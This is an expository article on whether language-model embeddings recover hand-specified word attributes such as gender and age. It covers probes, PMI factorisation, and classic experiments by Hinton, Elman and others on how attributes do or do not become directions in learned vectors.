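# Why language-model embeddings need not recover the attributes people specify, and what hand-designed feature spaces get wrong

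## Hand-built features, learned embeddings and degrees of recovery

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, or part of a word, inside a language model. The model learns these numbers from text during training, and nobody chooses them. People can also describe words with numbers they choose themselves, for instance by scoring each noun for gender, age and animacy (whether the word names a living being). In many sets of learned vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". This pattern does not show that training has reproduced the table of scores a person would have written, because a gender score may be computable from the learned numbers without being one of them. An attribute that seems obvious to a person may also be absent from the numbers entirely.

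### Tokens, embeddings and next-token prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "wasn't". Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How words are divided varies by language, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Short, common English words such as "man" and "girl" are usually single tokens, so in the examples below each word is one token.

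A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a blog post about the structure of these vectors, describes the whole set as a lookup table, with 50,000 tokens in the model it examines. According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, each embedding has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence. The layers of the network then combine it with information from the preceding tokens to produce a contextual representation, which differs between sentences. For example, "orange" has one embedding, but its contextual representation after "she peeled an" need not resemble the one after "he painted the door".

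At the far end of the network sits another set of vectors, the unembeddings, again one per token. The model takes its final vector for the current position, multiplies it number by number with a token's unembedding and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the token's score. A function called softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the rule as

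P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y)),

where x is the text so far, y is a candidate next token, and emb(x) is the final contextual vector, not the row in the input table. Some models use a single table for both jobs, so that a token's embedding and unembedding are the same vector. In others the two can differ, and a finding about one need not hold for the other.

Before training, every row of the embedding table is random, so the row for "girl" is no closer to "woman" than to "stone". Suppose the training text contains "the girl lost her shoes" and the model has processed the first three words. It looks up their rows, computes a final vector, and assigns each token a probability of coming next. The actual next token is "her", so the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "her". The training procedure then shifts each number that contributed, including those in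 the row for "girl", slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Billions of such corrections produce the finished table. Nobody labels "girl" as female or young. Any information about gender or age in the row for "girl" gets there because "girl" and "woman" receive similar corrections in some contexts, and "girl" and "boy" in others.

Older and simpler systems learn in much the same way. *Interactive Visualizations of Word Embeddings for K-12 Students* (Bandyopadhyay, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one version of word2vec, the 2013 method that made vector arithmetic on words famous. It begins with two tables of random vectors, one for words and one for the words found near them. For each pair of words, it computes a dot product, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and adjusts both vectors so that the value rises if the words occur near each other and falls if they do not. After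 training, it keeps only the first table. Word2vec has no layers between its tables, which makes it much easier to analyse than a transformer, the layered architecture of today's large language models.

### A table made by hand

People described words by chosen scores long before language models existed. In the embeddings chapter of an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea of a word as a point in space to the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in 1957 represented words by ratings for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. On those three scales, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Teachers still introduce embeddings this way. *Word Embeddings*, a set of classroom slides, scores words for gender and age: "man" is (1, 7), "woman" is (9, 7), "boy" is (1, 2) and "girl" is (9, 2).

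A two-valued version is easier to calculate with. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, use that coding in a mathematical model of text, where every word is a list of attributes worth +1 or −1. For the four person words, and one more, such a table looks like this:

| Word | Gender | Age | Animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | +1 | +1 |
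| woman | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| boy | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| girl | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| stone | no value | no value | −1 |

The signs are arbitrary, but the meaning of each column is fixed before anyone looks at any text. This makes the table useful for experiments. A researcher can write a generator that produces artificial text in which each word's behaviour depends on its row, train a model on that text, and compare the model's vectors with the table.

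"Stone" needs the animacy column, but its gender and age cells have no natural value. The classroom slides give "adult" and "monarch" a gender of 5, halfway along the scale, which is reasonable for words that apply to both men and women. A stone is not halfway between male and female, and entering a zero would be a design decision with its own consequences. A learned table has no empty cells, so "stone" has a number in every position, like any other token. Any formula that computes gender from a vector will also return a number for "stone", whether or not that number means anything. It is therefore best to start by comparing gender and age on the four words that have both.

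### Four degrees of recovery

To say that a model has "recovered" gender can mean at least four things. Write e(w) for the learned vector of a word w.

Gender is *decodable* if some function, linear or not, computes the gender of w from e(w). If every word has a different vector, this is trivially true, because a function can memorise the gender of each word. The definition is informative only if the function must also work on words that weren't used to choose it, or do clearly better on gender than on randomly assigned labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives memorisation of word identities as the reason researchers introduced such random-label controls.

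Gender is *linear* if there is one list of weights u and one constant b for which the weighted sum u · e(w) + b gives the gender of every word w. Gender then varies along a direction, and words with the same gender score lie at the same position along it. Lee and colleagues use this definition of linear representation but add an error tolerance, since real vectors never fit exactly.

An attribute can be decodable without being linearly decodable. Suppose training produced two-number vectors with "woman" at (1, 1), "girl" at (−1, −1), "man" at (1, −1) and "boy" at (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for the female words and −1 for the male ones, so gender can be computed from the vectors. But no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the female words from the male ones, because both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0), and so any weighted sum has the same average over both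 pairs.

Something similar happened with a network trained on records of Othello games. Lee and colleagues report that linear readouts of whether a disc was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while readouts of whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Colour is a product of ownership and whose turn it is, just as gender is a product in the example. The network held the information, but along a different attribute from the one a person would think to name. Days of the week pose a different problem because they form a cycle. The survey reports that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place them around a circle, which no single line can reproduce.

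Gender is *separate* from age if the step that changes gender is the same for adults and children and is at right angles to the step that changes age. Gender can be linear without being separate from age. For example, "woman" could be at (1.6, 0.8), "man" at (−0.4, 0.8), "girl" at (0.4, −0.8) and "boy" at (−1.6, −0.8). The steps from "man" to "woman" and from "boy" to "girl" are both (2, 0). Gender is linear because the first number minus three quarters of the second is exactly +1 for the female words and −1 for the male words. But the step from "boy" to "man" is (1.2, 1.6), which is not at right angles to the gender step. If we measure gender by how far a word lies in the man-to-woman direction, "woman" comes out four times as female as "girl", because the measurement includes part of the age difference.

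In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened earlier claims that the near-perpendicular directions found for unrelated concepts reflected something about the concepts.

Gender is *aligned with an axis* if it is separate and its direction is also one of the coordinate axes. Only one stored number then changes with gender, and that number does not change with age. The hand-built table works this way, and so does the model people usually imagine when they think of "a gender dimension".

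Rotating the four person words' gender and age coordinates from the table anticlockwise by about 37 degrees is enough to lose this alignment. Each word's first number becomes 0.8 × gender − 0.6 × age, and its second becomes 0.6 × gender + 0.8 × age.

| Word | Before (gender, age) | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, +1) | (−1.4, 0.2) |
| woman | (+1, +1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| boy | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |
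| girl | (+1, −1) | (1.4, −0.2) |

The distances between words are unchanged. The step from "man" to "woman" is now (1.6, 1.2), the same as the step from "boy" to "girl", and it is still perpendicular to the age step of (−1.2, 1.6). Gender is 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second. This linear formula recovers gender exactly and separately from age, although neither stored number is gender. The first number is seven times as large for "girl" as for "woman". If the turn had been 45 degrees, the first number would be zero for both "woman" and "boy", and someone who inspected only that number would conclude that it had nothing to do with gender.

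Learned vectors resemble the rotated table far more than the original. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues plotted 300-number vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text and found that component 126 was positive for "uncle", "boy" and "he" and negative for "aunt", "girl" and "she". The classroom slides, which use the same demonstration, include the statement "gender is 126", but the researchers more carefully describe 126 as one of several components that seem to go with gender, and say that meaning is generally spread over many components. They had to construct a usable gender coordinate by averaging the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". There is also a general reason to expect misalignment, because rotating both tables together doesn't change predictions that depend only on dot products.

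Recovery can also be partial at any of these degrees. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that a simple regression recovers the number of characters in a token from its embedding very cleanly. For countries and their capitals, the average difference between the two embeddings accounted for only 18.58 per cent of the variance in pairs left out of the average, against 0.25 per cent for a random vector. The pairs share a direction, but it captures the relation far less completely than a column in a table would.

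### Counts, components and probes

Four tools come up repeatedly in work on these questions. The simplest is a co-occurrence count, the number of times two words appear within a few words of each other. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, near "strawberry" 60 times and near "digital" 5 times. A word's row of counts is already a vector, but it is as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros.

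Raw counts favour frequent words, which turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ].

If two words each have a probability of one in a thousand, they would occur together by chance once in a million cases. If they occur together four times in a million, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words occur together less often than expected by chance.

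Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and orders them by how widely the vectors spread along each. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that these directions will probably capture meaningful differences but need not match the features a person has in mind. In the four-word example, the points spread equally in every direction, so the analysis could return any rotated pair of directions instead of gender and age. If gender had moved the vectors twice as far as age, the first component would have been gender.

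A linear probe instead starts from the attribute. The researcher collects vectors for words whose gender is known, fits a weighted sum to predict gender, and tests the result on other words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the formula as Wh + b, where h is the vector and W and b are the fitted numbers, so a probe directly tests linearity. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network tests for decodability in the wider sense.

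A successful probe shows that an attribute is present, not that the model uses it, and the same is true of all four degrees of recovery. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes presence from use, and the token-length direction illustrates the difference. One reader of *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* removed that direction from the embeddings of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and saw almost no change in where the model predicted line breaks, although token length should matter for that task. Another commenter had found a large effect in a different model.

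### The question in exact form

Suppose a person assigns each word a list of d attributes, and a generator produces text in which a word's behaviour depends only on that list. A model trains on the text by next-token prediction, without access to the list. Can each attribute be decoded from the model's vectors, and is it represented linearly, separately from the other attributes, and in alignment with an axis? Which properties of the generator, the vocabulary and the model determine the answers?

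The answer also depends on where in the model one looks. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the attribute and the data. Gender might be represented linearly in the embedding table but not in the unembeddings, or only after several layers have added context.

For one simplified case there is a derivation. Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute influences a word's company independently of the others, and they build vectors directly from the PMI table, with no neural network involved. Each word's vector is then a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute:

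e(w) = c + a₁(w) u₁ + a₂(w) u₂ + … + a_d(w) u_d,

where a₁(w) is the word's value for the first attribute and u₁ is the direction that belongs to it. If none of the directions that carry an attribute can be made by combining the others, every attribute is linear. The derivation leaves the choice of coordinates open, since the vectors can be written in "any orthonormal basis", that is, in any set of perpendicular axes. Even when the text comes straight from the table and the attributes act independently, then, linearity is a reasonable thing to expect, and alignment with an axis would need some further cause.

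## Which attributes leave a trace in the text

An attribute can affect a language model's vectors only if it changes which words occur around a word, or how often they occur there. Suppose a person enters an age for every noun in a table, then writes a grammar that never uses the age column. Training on the resulting text cannot recover the ages, because the model receives only tokens. Korchinski and colleagues assume this condition holds when they derive their additive formula, since their model of text lets every attribute influence a word's neighbours.

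### The condition for telling two words apart

*Learning Partitions from Context* (Buchholz, 2024) states the condition exactly for a simplified language. Each sentence has a fixed number of slots, the words that can fill a slot belong to a few hidden classes, and some outcome, such as the next token, depends only on those classes. A learner can distinguish two classes only if swapping one for the other changes the outcome for at least one way of filling the other slots. If the swap never changes the outcome, more text will not help. If it sometimes does, the learner can recover the grouping but not its name. For example, it can find that "girl" belongs with "woman", but nothing in the text labels the group as female.

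When the condition holds, the sample can be far smaller than the set of possible sentences. Buchholz proves that when words are assigned to classes at random, the number of examples needed grows as N ln N, where N is the number of words per slot, while the number of possible three-slot sentences grows as N³.

### Three one-line grammars

Suppose a generator writes sentences of this form:

the N lost P shoes, where P is "her" if N is female and "his" if N is male.

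After "the girl lost", the next word is always "her", and after "the boy lost" it is always "his". Training therefore adjusts the embeddings of "girl" and "boy" in opposite directions, so the embeddings can come to encode gender. A rule that only living things can "sleep" would let embeddings encode animacy in the same way.

However, this cue affects only one of the model's two tables. Gender changes what follows the noun, so it affects the embedding of "girl", which the model uses to predict later words. The model uses the unembedding of "girl" to score it as the word after "the", and "the" precedes every noun in this grammar. If each sentence is independent of the last, nothing in training separates the unembeddings of male and female nouns. A French article such as "une" affects the noun's unembedding instead, because it comes before the noun and helps to predict it. A model that uses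 a single table for both jobs can pick up either cue in the same vector.

The same grammar leaves age without any trace. "Man" and "boy" both lose "his" shoes, and if they are equally common, exchanging them throughout the corpus changes none of its statistics. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves what then happens to the output vectors, the unembeddings. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the contexts of two words, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let D be the distance between the two vectors. Then

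√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − s ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + s, with s = √(ε/p).

Here ε is the model's remaining prediction error, p is the probability of the rarer word, and b and B are constants that depend on how much the contextual vectors vary. If the error is zero and b is greater than zero, words with identical contexts must have identical vectors. A simulation used 16 groups of words but did not show the model the group labels. The distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

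The bound is loose for rare words. With an error of 0.0001, s is about 0.32 for a word that makes up a thousandth of the text. For a word ten times rarer, s is 1, which covers the whole range of H, so the theorem gives no information. Unequal frequency also breaks the argument. If the generator chose "man" twice as often as "boy" in every context, the score of "man" would have to be log 2 higher everywhere, and in a model with no separate term for frequency, the two words' vectors would have to differ. If every adult word were more common than every young one, a probe that had found frequency could appear to have found age.

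No such theorem covers the input embedding table. The rows for "man" and "boy" start at different random values, and the later layers can ignore the difference. The remaining difference is enough to identify each word, but the vector from "boy" to "man" need not resemble the vector from "girl" to "woman".

Now keep the pronoun rule and restrict the vocabulary:

the N lost P shoes, where N is "man", "grandfather", "girl" or "schoolgirl".

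Every male word is now adult and every female word is young. A rule that chose "her" for the young and "his" for adults would produce exactly the same text. A probe for gender and a probe for age would have the same training labels, so they would be the same probe, and the question of which attribute the model has learned has no answer. Adding "woman" or "boy" to the vocabulary would distinguish the two attributes, because the gender rule and the age rule would choose different pronouns for the new word.

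Attributes in ordinary text usually overlap only in part, but that can be enough to make a probe's results misleading. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), a linear model fitted to the year a person's working life began predicted birth year more accurately than one fitted to birth year itself. The network may also represent one of two redundant attributes more strongly for reasons unrelated to the data. Hermann (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that when either of two features was enough to predict the label in a synthetic task, networks preferentially represented the feature that was easier to decode linearly before training.

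A neighbouring word can also duplicate an attribute. Huebner and Willits (2021), in *Scaffolded input promotes atomic organization in the recurrent neural network language model*, generated four-word sequences of the form A X B Y, with 32 words for each slot. The X-words belonged to four categories, each followed by its own group of Y-words. When the B-words were random, the learned embeddings of the X-words grouped perfectly by category. When the B-word predicted the Y-word's category as well as the X-word did, accuracy fell to about 0.8 for the X-words and reached about 0.96 for the B-words, where chance is 0.5. The X-word's category still determined the Y-word's category as strictly as before, but the network had spread the information over two words, so the X-word's embedding no longer had to encode all of it.

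An attribute may also matter only in combination with another word's value:

the N and the M V, where V is "agreed" if N and M are the same age and "argued" if they are not.

With equal numbers of adults and children, "man" and "boy" are each followed by "agreed" half the time, so both nouns have zero PMI with either verb. A method that uses only counts of word pairs will not detect age in this corpus, even though age determines every verb. To predict the verb, the model has to combine the two nouns.

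Such attributes can take longer to learn. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) compared ordinary addition with modular addition, in which sums wrap round to the start after a fixed number. In ordinary addition, a large number tends to go with a large answer whatever the other number is, and the embeddings formed an ordered line early in training. In modular addition, each number on its own goes with every answer equally often. The early embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network failed at the task. The embeddings formed a ring only later. Yao and colleagues' explanation applies to networks that start with very small weights. The part of each correction that depends on a combination is multiplied by extra factors of these weights, so it is negligible until they have grown.

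Combinations can also be computationally hard to learn. Buchholz considers sentences with three slots, where the words for each slot fall into two classes and a sentence counts as true when exactly two of its words belong to the marked class. Deciding whether any assignment of words to classes fits a given set of examples is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For random assignments, gradient descent can succeed in certain settings with on the order of N² ln² N examples, considerably more than the N ln N that would suffice in principle.

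### Hinton's family trees

An early network shows how a task can preserve some attributes of a person and drop another. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Twelve relations, such as "father", "niece" and "wife", connect the people. The trees yield 104 facts, each posed as a question such as "Colin, aunt, ?", where the correct answer is the names of Colin's two aunts.

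Each person had a separate input unit, so any two people were equally similar at the start. The 24 person inputs fed a bottleneck of six units, whose activity served as the learned vector for that person. The relation terms had six units of their own. Further layers combined the two vectors and activated the answer. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. Of the four facts Hinton had held back, it answered all four correctly in one run and three in another.

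Hinton then inspected the weights leading into the six person units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 represented generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 represented the branch of the family. None of the six represented the person's sex.

Hinton thought the person units probably omitted sex because all 12 relation terms in the task already fix the sex of the answer. One of the six relation units encoded only that. Colin and Charlotte, for example, are brother and sister, so they have the same father, mother, uncles and aunts. The only other questions about them ask for Colin's sister and Charlotte's brother. Even if both had the same vector, the network could answer "Charlotte" whenever the relation was "sister" and "Colin" whenever it was "brother". Hinton added that a term such as "spouse" would have favoured encoding sex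 in the person units. Christopher and Penelope are married to each other, so the question "spouse?" has a different answer for each, and the network would need different vectors for them to answer correctly.

The data contained information about sex, since "wife" occurs only after a man's name. But the network received the relation as an input and never had to predict it, so its task did not reward learning a person's sex. A next-token model trained on the same facts, written as sequences like "Christopher wife Penelope", would also have to predict the second word, and could reduce its error by learning that Christopher is male. Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that weights which did not help with the task would fade. This makes it less likely that remnants of the random initial weights obscured the result.

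### Elman's generated sentences

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a network to predict the next word. A program generated the training text by filling sentence templates with words from 13 noun and verb classes, including human nouns ("man", "woman"), animals ("cat", "mouse") and inanimate nouns ("book", "rock"). One template was a human noun followed by an intransitive verb, as in "woman sleep". Another was an aggressive animal, the verb "eat" and a human noun, as in "dragon eat man". The vocabulary had 29 words. The program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words and joined them into a stream of about 27,500 words, with no breaks between sentences.

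Each word switched on its own input, so the inputs contained no information about which words were similar. The network was recurrent, meaning its 150 hidden units received their own previous values along with the current word. After six passes through the text, its outputs were close to the true probabilities of each possible next word (average cosine 0.916).

To see what the hidden units had learned, Elman averaged the hidden state for each of the 29 words over all its contexts and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The templates account for these divisions. For example, humans and animals both eat in the templates, but only humans think and sleep.

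Elman reported no division of the human nouns by gender or age, and no template could have produced one. "Man" and "woman" belong to the same class in the generator and can fill the same slots. The network still kept individual words apart. In a second analysis of all the separate occurrences, no occurrence of one word fell into another word's branch. "Boy" and "girl" formed two branches with similar internal arrangements, in which uses at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did uses at the end. The hidden states therefore distinguished "boy" from "girl" but showed no sign of gender as an attribute that other words share.

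Tony Plate pointed out to Elman a weakness in using averages. A hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words, so averaging could group them together even in an untrained network. Elman answered that the separate occurrences gave the same tree. In another test, he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the trained network without further learning. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Since the network had never trained on "zog", the word's position must have come from the words around it. The clusters are therefore stronger evidence about contextual representations than about the vector that belongs to a word by itself.

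### Gender cues in a French-like corpus

*Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias* (Conti and Wisniewski, 2023) separates these two sources of information using text generated from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand a sentence into phrases and words with fixed probabilities. French suits this experiment because only some contexts reveal a noun's gender. "Une artiste" refers to a woman, while "chaque artiste" ("each artist") can refer to a man or a woman.

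In their main experiment, every noun had a gender in the grammar, but some nouns appeared only with articles and adjectives that showed it, and others only with neutral ones. They trained small transformers with three layers on 10,000 sentences. A probe then predicted each noun's gender from its contextual representation in the final layer. The probe's training data contained none of the nouns in the test. The accuracies are averages over 20 models:

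| Noun's contexts in training | Tested without a gender cue | Tested with a gender cue |
|---|---|---|
| Never showed gender | 50.37% | 95.84% |
| Always showed gender | 99.26% | 99.99% |

The 50.37 per cent accuracy is chance level, which is the correct result because gender had no effect on the text for those nouns. It was only an entry in the designer's table, like age in the shoe grammar. When the test sentence supplied a cue, accuracy for the same nouns rose to almost 96 per cent because the model took the gender from the neighbouring words. Only the 99.26 per cent result requires the model to have stored gender with the noun, since those test sentences gave no other indication of it.

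In follow-up experiments, Conti and Wisniewski added nouns like "artiste" that can take either gender. Most of the errors came in sentences with no gender cue. When there was a cue, the probe's answer matched it almost every time, even for nouns that had always been paired with the opposite gender in training. Without one, the probe favoured the noun's more common gender, but only weakly. It classified nouns that had been feminine in 75 per cent of their gendered contexts as feminine 60.93 per cent of the time. A classifier with access to the counts would have chosen feminine for nearly all of them, so the vectors held less information about gender than the training text did.

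A noun's frequency had a smaller effect. In neutral contexts, accuracy was 73.87 per cent for the rarest quarter of nouns and 77.30 per cent for the most common quarter. With a cue, it was about 98 per cent for both. When the training text had never shown a noun's gender, some models defaulted to the majority gender and others to the minority. Some had a strong preference even when the corpus contained equal numbers of masculine and feminine phrases. A researcher who trained only one model could have mistaken such a preference for something learned from the data.

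A language model that has already learned how grammatical gender works can learn a new noun's gender from few revealing contexts. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) trained two models on French Wikipedia, then added new nouns, each made by averaging the vectors of two existing nouns of opposite gender, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). With only their embedding layers updated, the models needed just one or two sentences containing a gendered article, adjective or participle to predict agreement in a different construction. Some of these sentences used the article "l'", which hides gender, so only the adjective or participle could reveal it. The models remained less accurate on feminine nouns than on masculine ones, even after ten examples.

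### What a corpus designer should check

A designer who cannot find an attribute in a model's vectors should first check the grammar that generated the text. For each attribute, there should be two words that differ only in that attribute and a context where swapping them changes the probability of some other word. The designer can calculate this from the grammar. Whether the affected word comes before or after the swapped noun determines whether to expect the attribute in the embeddings or the unembeddings. If the swap changes the frequency of combinations of words but not of any single word, a model based on word pairs will miss the attribute, and a larger model may need longer training to learn it.

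The designer should separately check the table of attributes for any column that equals another column or a weighted sum of several others, because no experiment on that vocabulary can separate them. If columns are only correlated, the designer should add words that break the pattern. The designer should also compare the attribute with word frequency and with neighbouring words that might carry the same cue.

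Whether a model learns an attribute also depends on how much the attribute improves its predictions. In "the girl lost her shoes", a model that ignores gender has to split its probability between "her" and "his", which adds log 2, or 0.69, to its loss on that word. Averaged over the five words of the sentence, the increase is about 0.14 per word. If only one sentence in a hundred contained a possessive, the average increase would be 0.0014 per word, and a model could come very close to the lowest possible loss without learning gender.

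A grammatical rule may also apply too rarely in the sample to reveal a word's attributes. If 400 nouns have frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the most common takes about 15 per cent of the noun positions and the least common about 0.04 per cent. In 10,000 noun positions, the least common noun appears about four times, and if half of its contexts don't mark gender, only about two of those occurrences reveal it.

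Work on audio suggests that such counts can predict what a model will learn. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) compared collections of captioned recordings used to train models to match each recording with its caption. Models learned tone of voice from only one collection, in which the spoken words stayed the same and only the tone varied. Another collection named an emotion in every caption, but models trained on it did not learn tone. A measure of how easily the captions could be confused, computed before training, identified the successful collection. Next-token prediction is a different task, but there too, mentioning an attribute often probably won't teach it to a model unless the task depends on it.

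Finally, the designer can add a random-label control, which is a column of random values that no rule uses. The probe has to score higher on a real attribute than on that column.

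## How word statistics turn attributes into directions

An attribute that affects a word's neighbours leaves a pattern in the table of co-occurrence counts. Whether the attribute becomes a direction in the word vectors depends on how its effect on the counts combines with the effects of other attributes. Korchinski and colleagues' additive formula depends on the attributes acting independently.

### From attributes to co-occurrence

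Korchinski and colleagues begin with a vocabulary that contains one word for every combination of d attributes, each worth +1 or −1. Independence means that the attributes' effects on co-occurrence multiply:

P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = F₁(i, j) × F₂(i, j) × … × F_d(i, j).

The left side is the ratio whose logarithm is PMI. If an attribute's two values are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the two words share a value and 1 − s when they differ, where s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute's signal.

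Suppose gender has a strength of 0.5, age has a strength of 0.2, and the vocabulary consists of "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" in equal numbers. These are the values for "man":

| Pair | Gender factor | Age factor | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man, man | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| man, boy | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| man, woman | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.511 |
| man, girl | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.916 |

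The full table of ratios has four rows and four columns. We build it by replacing each entry in the two-by-two table for gender with the whole table for age, multiplied by that entry. This is called a Kronecker product. Each further attribute doubles the number of rows and columns in the same way.

This structure makes the table's eigenvectors easy to find. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, that the table only rescales when it multiplies the list, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Korchinski and colleagues look for word vectors, each with K numbers, whose dot products match the table as closely as possible. The best solution uses the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate for every word.

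The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are products of the eigenvectors of the small tables. The table for a balanced attribute has two eigenvectors, a constant (1, 1) and a contrast (1, −1). Gender and age therefore give four eigenvectors. One is constant over all the words, one is gender, one is age, and the last is gender multiplied by age. In the table of ratios, their eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, in that order.

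The product is +1 for "woman" and "boy" and −1 for "man" and "girl", which matches no attribute anyone specified. If the vectors have enough dimensions for all four eigenvectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is 1.41 along gender and 0.63 along the product, while the step from "boy" to "girl" is 1.41 along gender and −0.63 along the product. The two steps are no longer parallel, with a cosine of only 0.67. Products can also displace real attributes. If two attributes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, their product has a strength of 0.72, so it takes up a dimension before a third attribute with a strength of 0.1 does.

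### What the logarithm changes

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each attribute contributes a separate term to the PMI. For a balanced attribute with values a(i) and a(j), the term is

log F(i, j) = δ + γ a(i) a(j), with γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)].

No term contains two different attributes, so the eigenvector for gender times age now has an eigenvalue of zero. The constant δ is the same for every pair of words, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison between them.

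For gender, γ is 0.549, and for age it is 0.203. With four words, the eigenvalues are four times as large, 2.197 and 0.811. Each word's entry in an eigenvector of length 1 is +½ or −½, so the coordinates are half the square roots of the eigenvalues, ±0.741 and ±0.450:

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.741 | +0.450 |
| woman | +0.741 | +0.450 |
| boy | −0.741 | −0.450 |
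| girl | +0.741 | −0.450 |

The dot product of "man" and "boy" is 0.549 − 0.203 = 0.346, which equals their PMI, 0.182, minus the constant, −0.164. Both gender steps are (1.482, 0), and both age steps are (0, 0.900), so gender and age are linear and separate. They line up with the axes only because the table's axes are the eigenvectors, and any rotation would preserve the dot products.

If the vectors have only one dimension, it encodes gender, the attribute with the larger eigenvalue. "Man" and "boy" both become −0.741, "woman" and "girl" both become +0.741, and no probe can recover age from the vectors, even though the text contains as much information about age as before. A failure to recover a weak attribute can therefore come from vectors with too few dimensions rather than from the generator.

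When one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the logarithm gains terms that depend on each word separately. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the PMI vectors are still affine in the attributes (each coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of attribute values), so d attributes need at most d + 1 dimensions. But the extra terms mix every attribute with the constant eigenvector, and through it with the other attributes. A principal component can then combine gender and age even though the two act independently.

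### Tests on Wikipedia and on damaged data

Korchinski and colleagues tested the theory with word vectors built from Wikipedia co-occurrences and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The benchmark has 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats". An answer is correct if the right word is the closest to the point that vector arithmetic gives. As the theory predicts, vectors built from logarithms scored higher than those built from the ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions increased. In artificial data with eight attributes, the logarithm gave perfect accuracy from eight dimensions upwards, whatever the strengths of the attributes.

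Many pairs of words never occur together in Wikipedia, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking logarithms, a step the clean model does not need. Results depend heavily on how such pairs are handled. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) factored the PMI matrix of Wikipedia by ordinary least squares and got only 8.4 per cent of analogies right. Replacing negative PMI values with zero raised this to 50.6 per cent, and word2vec reached 68.0 per cent. They attribute the poor result to extreme values for rare pairs, which dominate the fit. An attribute can therefore have an exact direction in the theoretical PMI matrix and still be hard to extract from an estimate of it.

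Ordinary noise does less harm, provided the vocabulary is large. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the largest spurious eigenvalue from random noise grows with the square root of that number. With eight attributes and 256 words, an attribute as weak as age in the example has an eigenvalue of about 52, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every PMI entry produces eigenvalues up to about 32. With four words, the same noise would produce eigenvalues of around 4, enough to obscure both gender and age. A small synthetic vocabulary is therefore much more vulnerable to sampling error.

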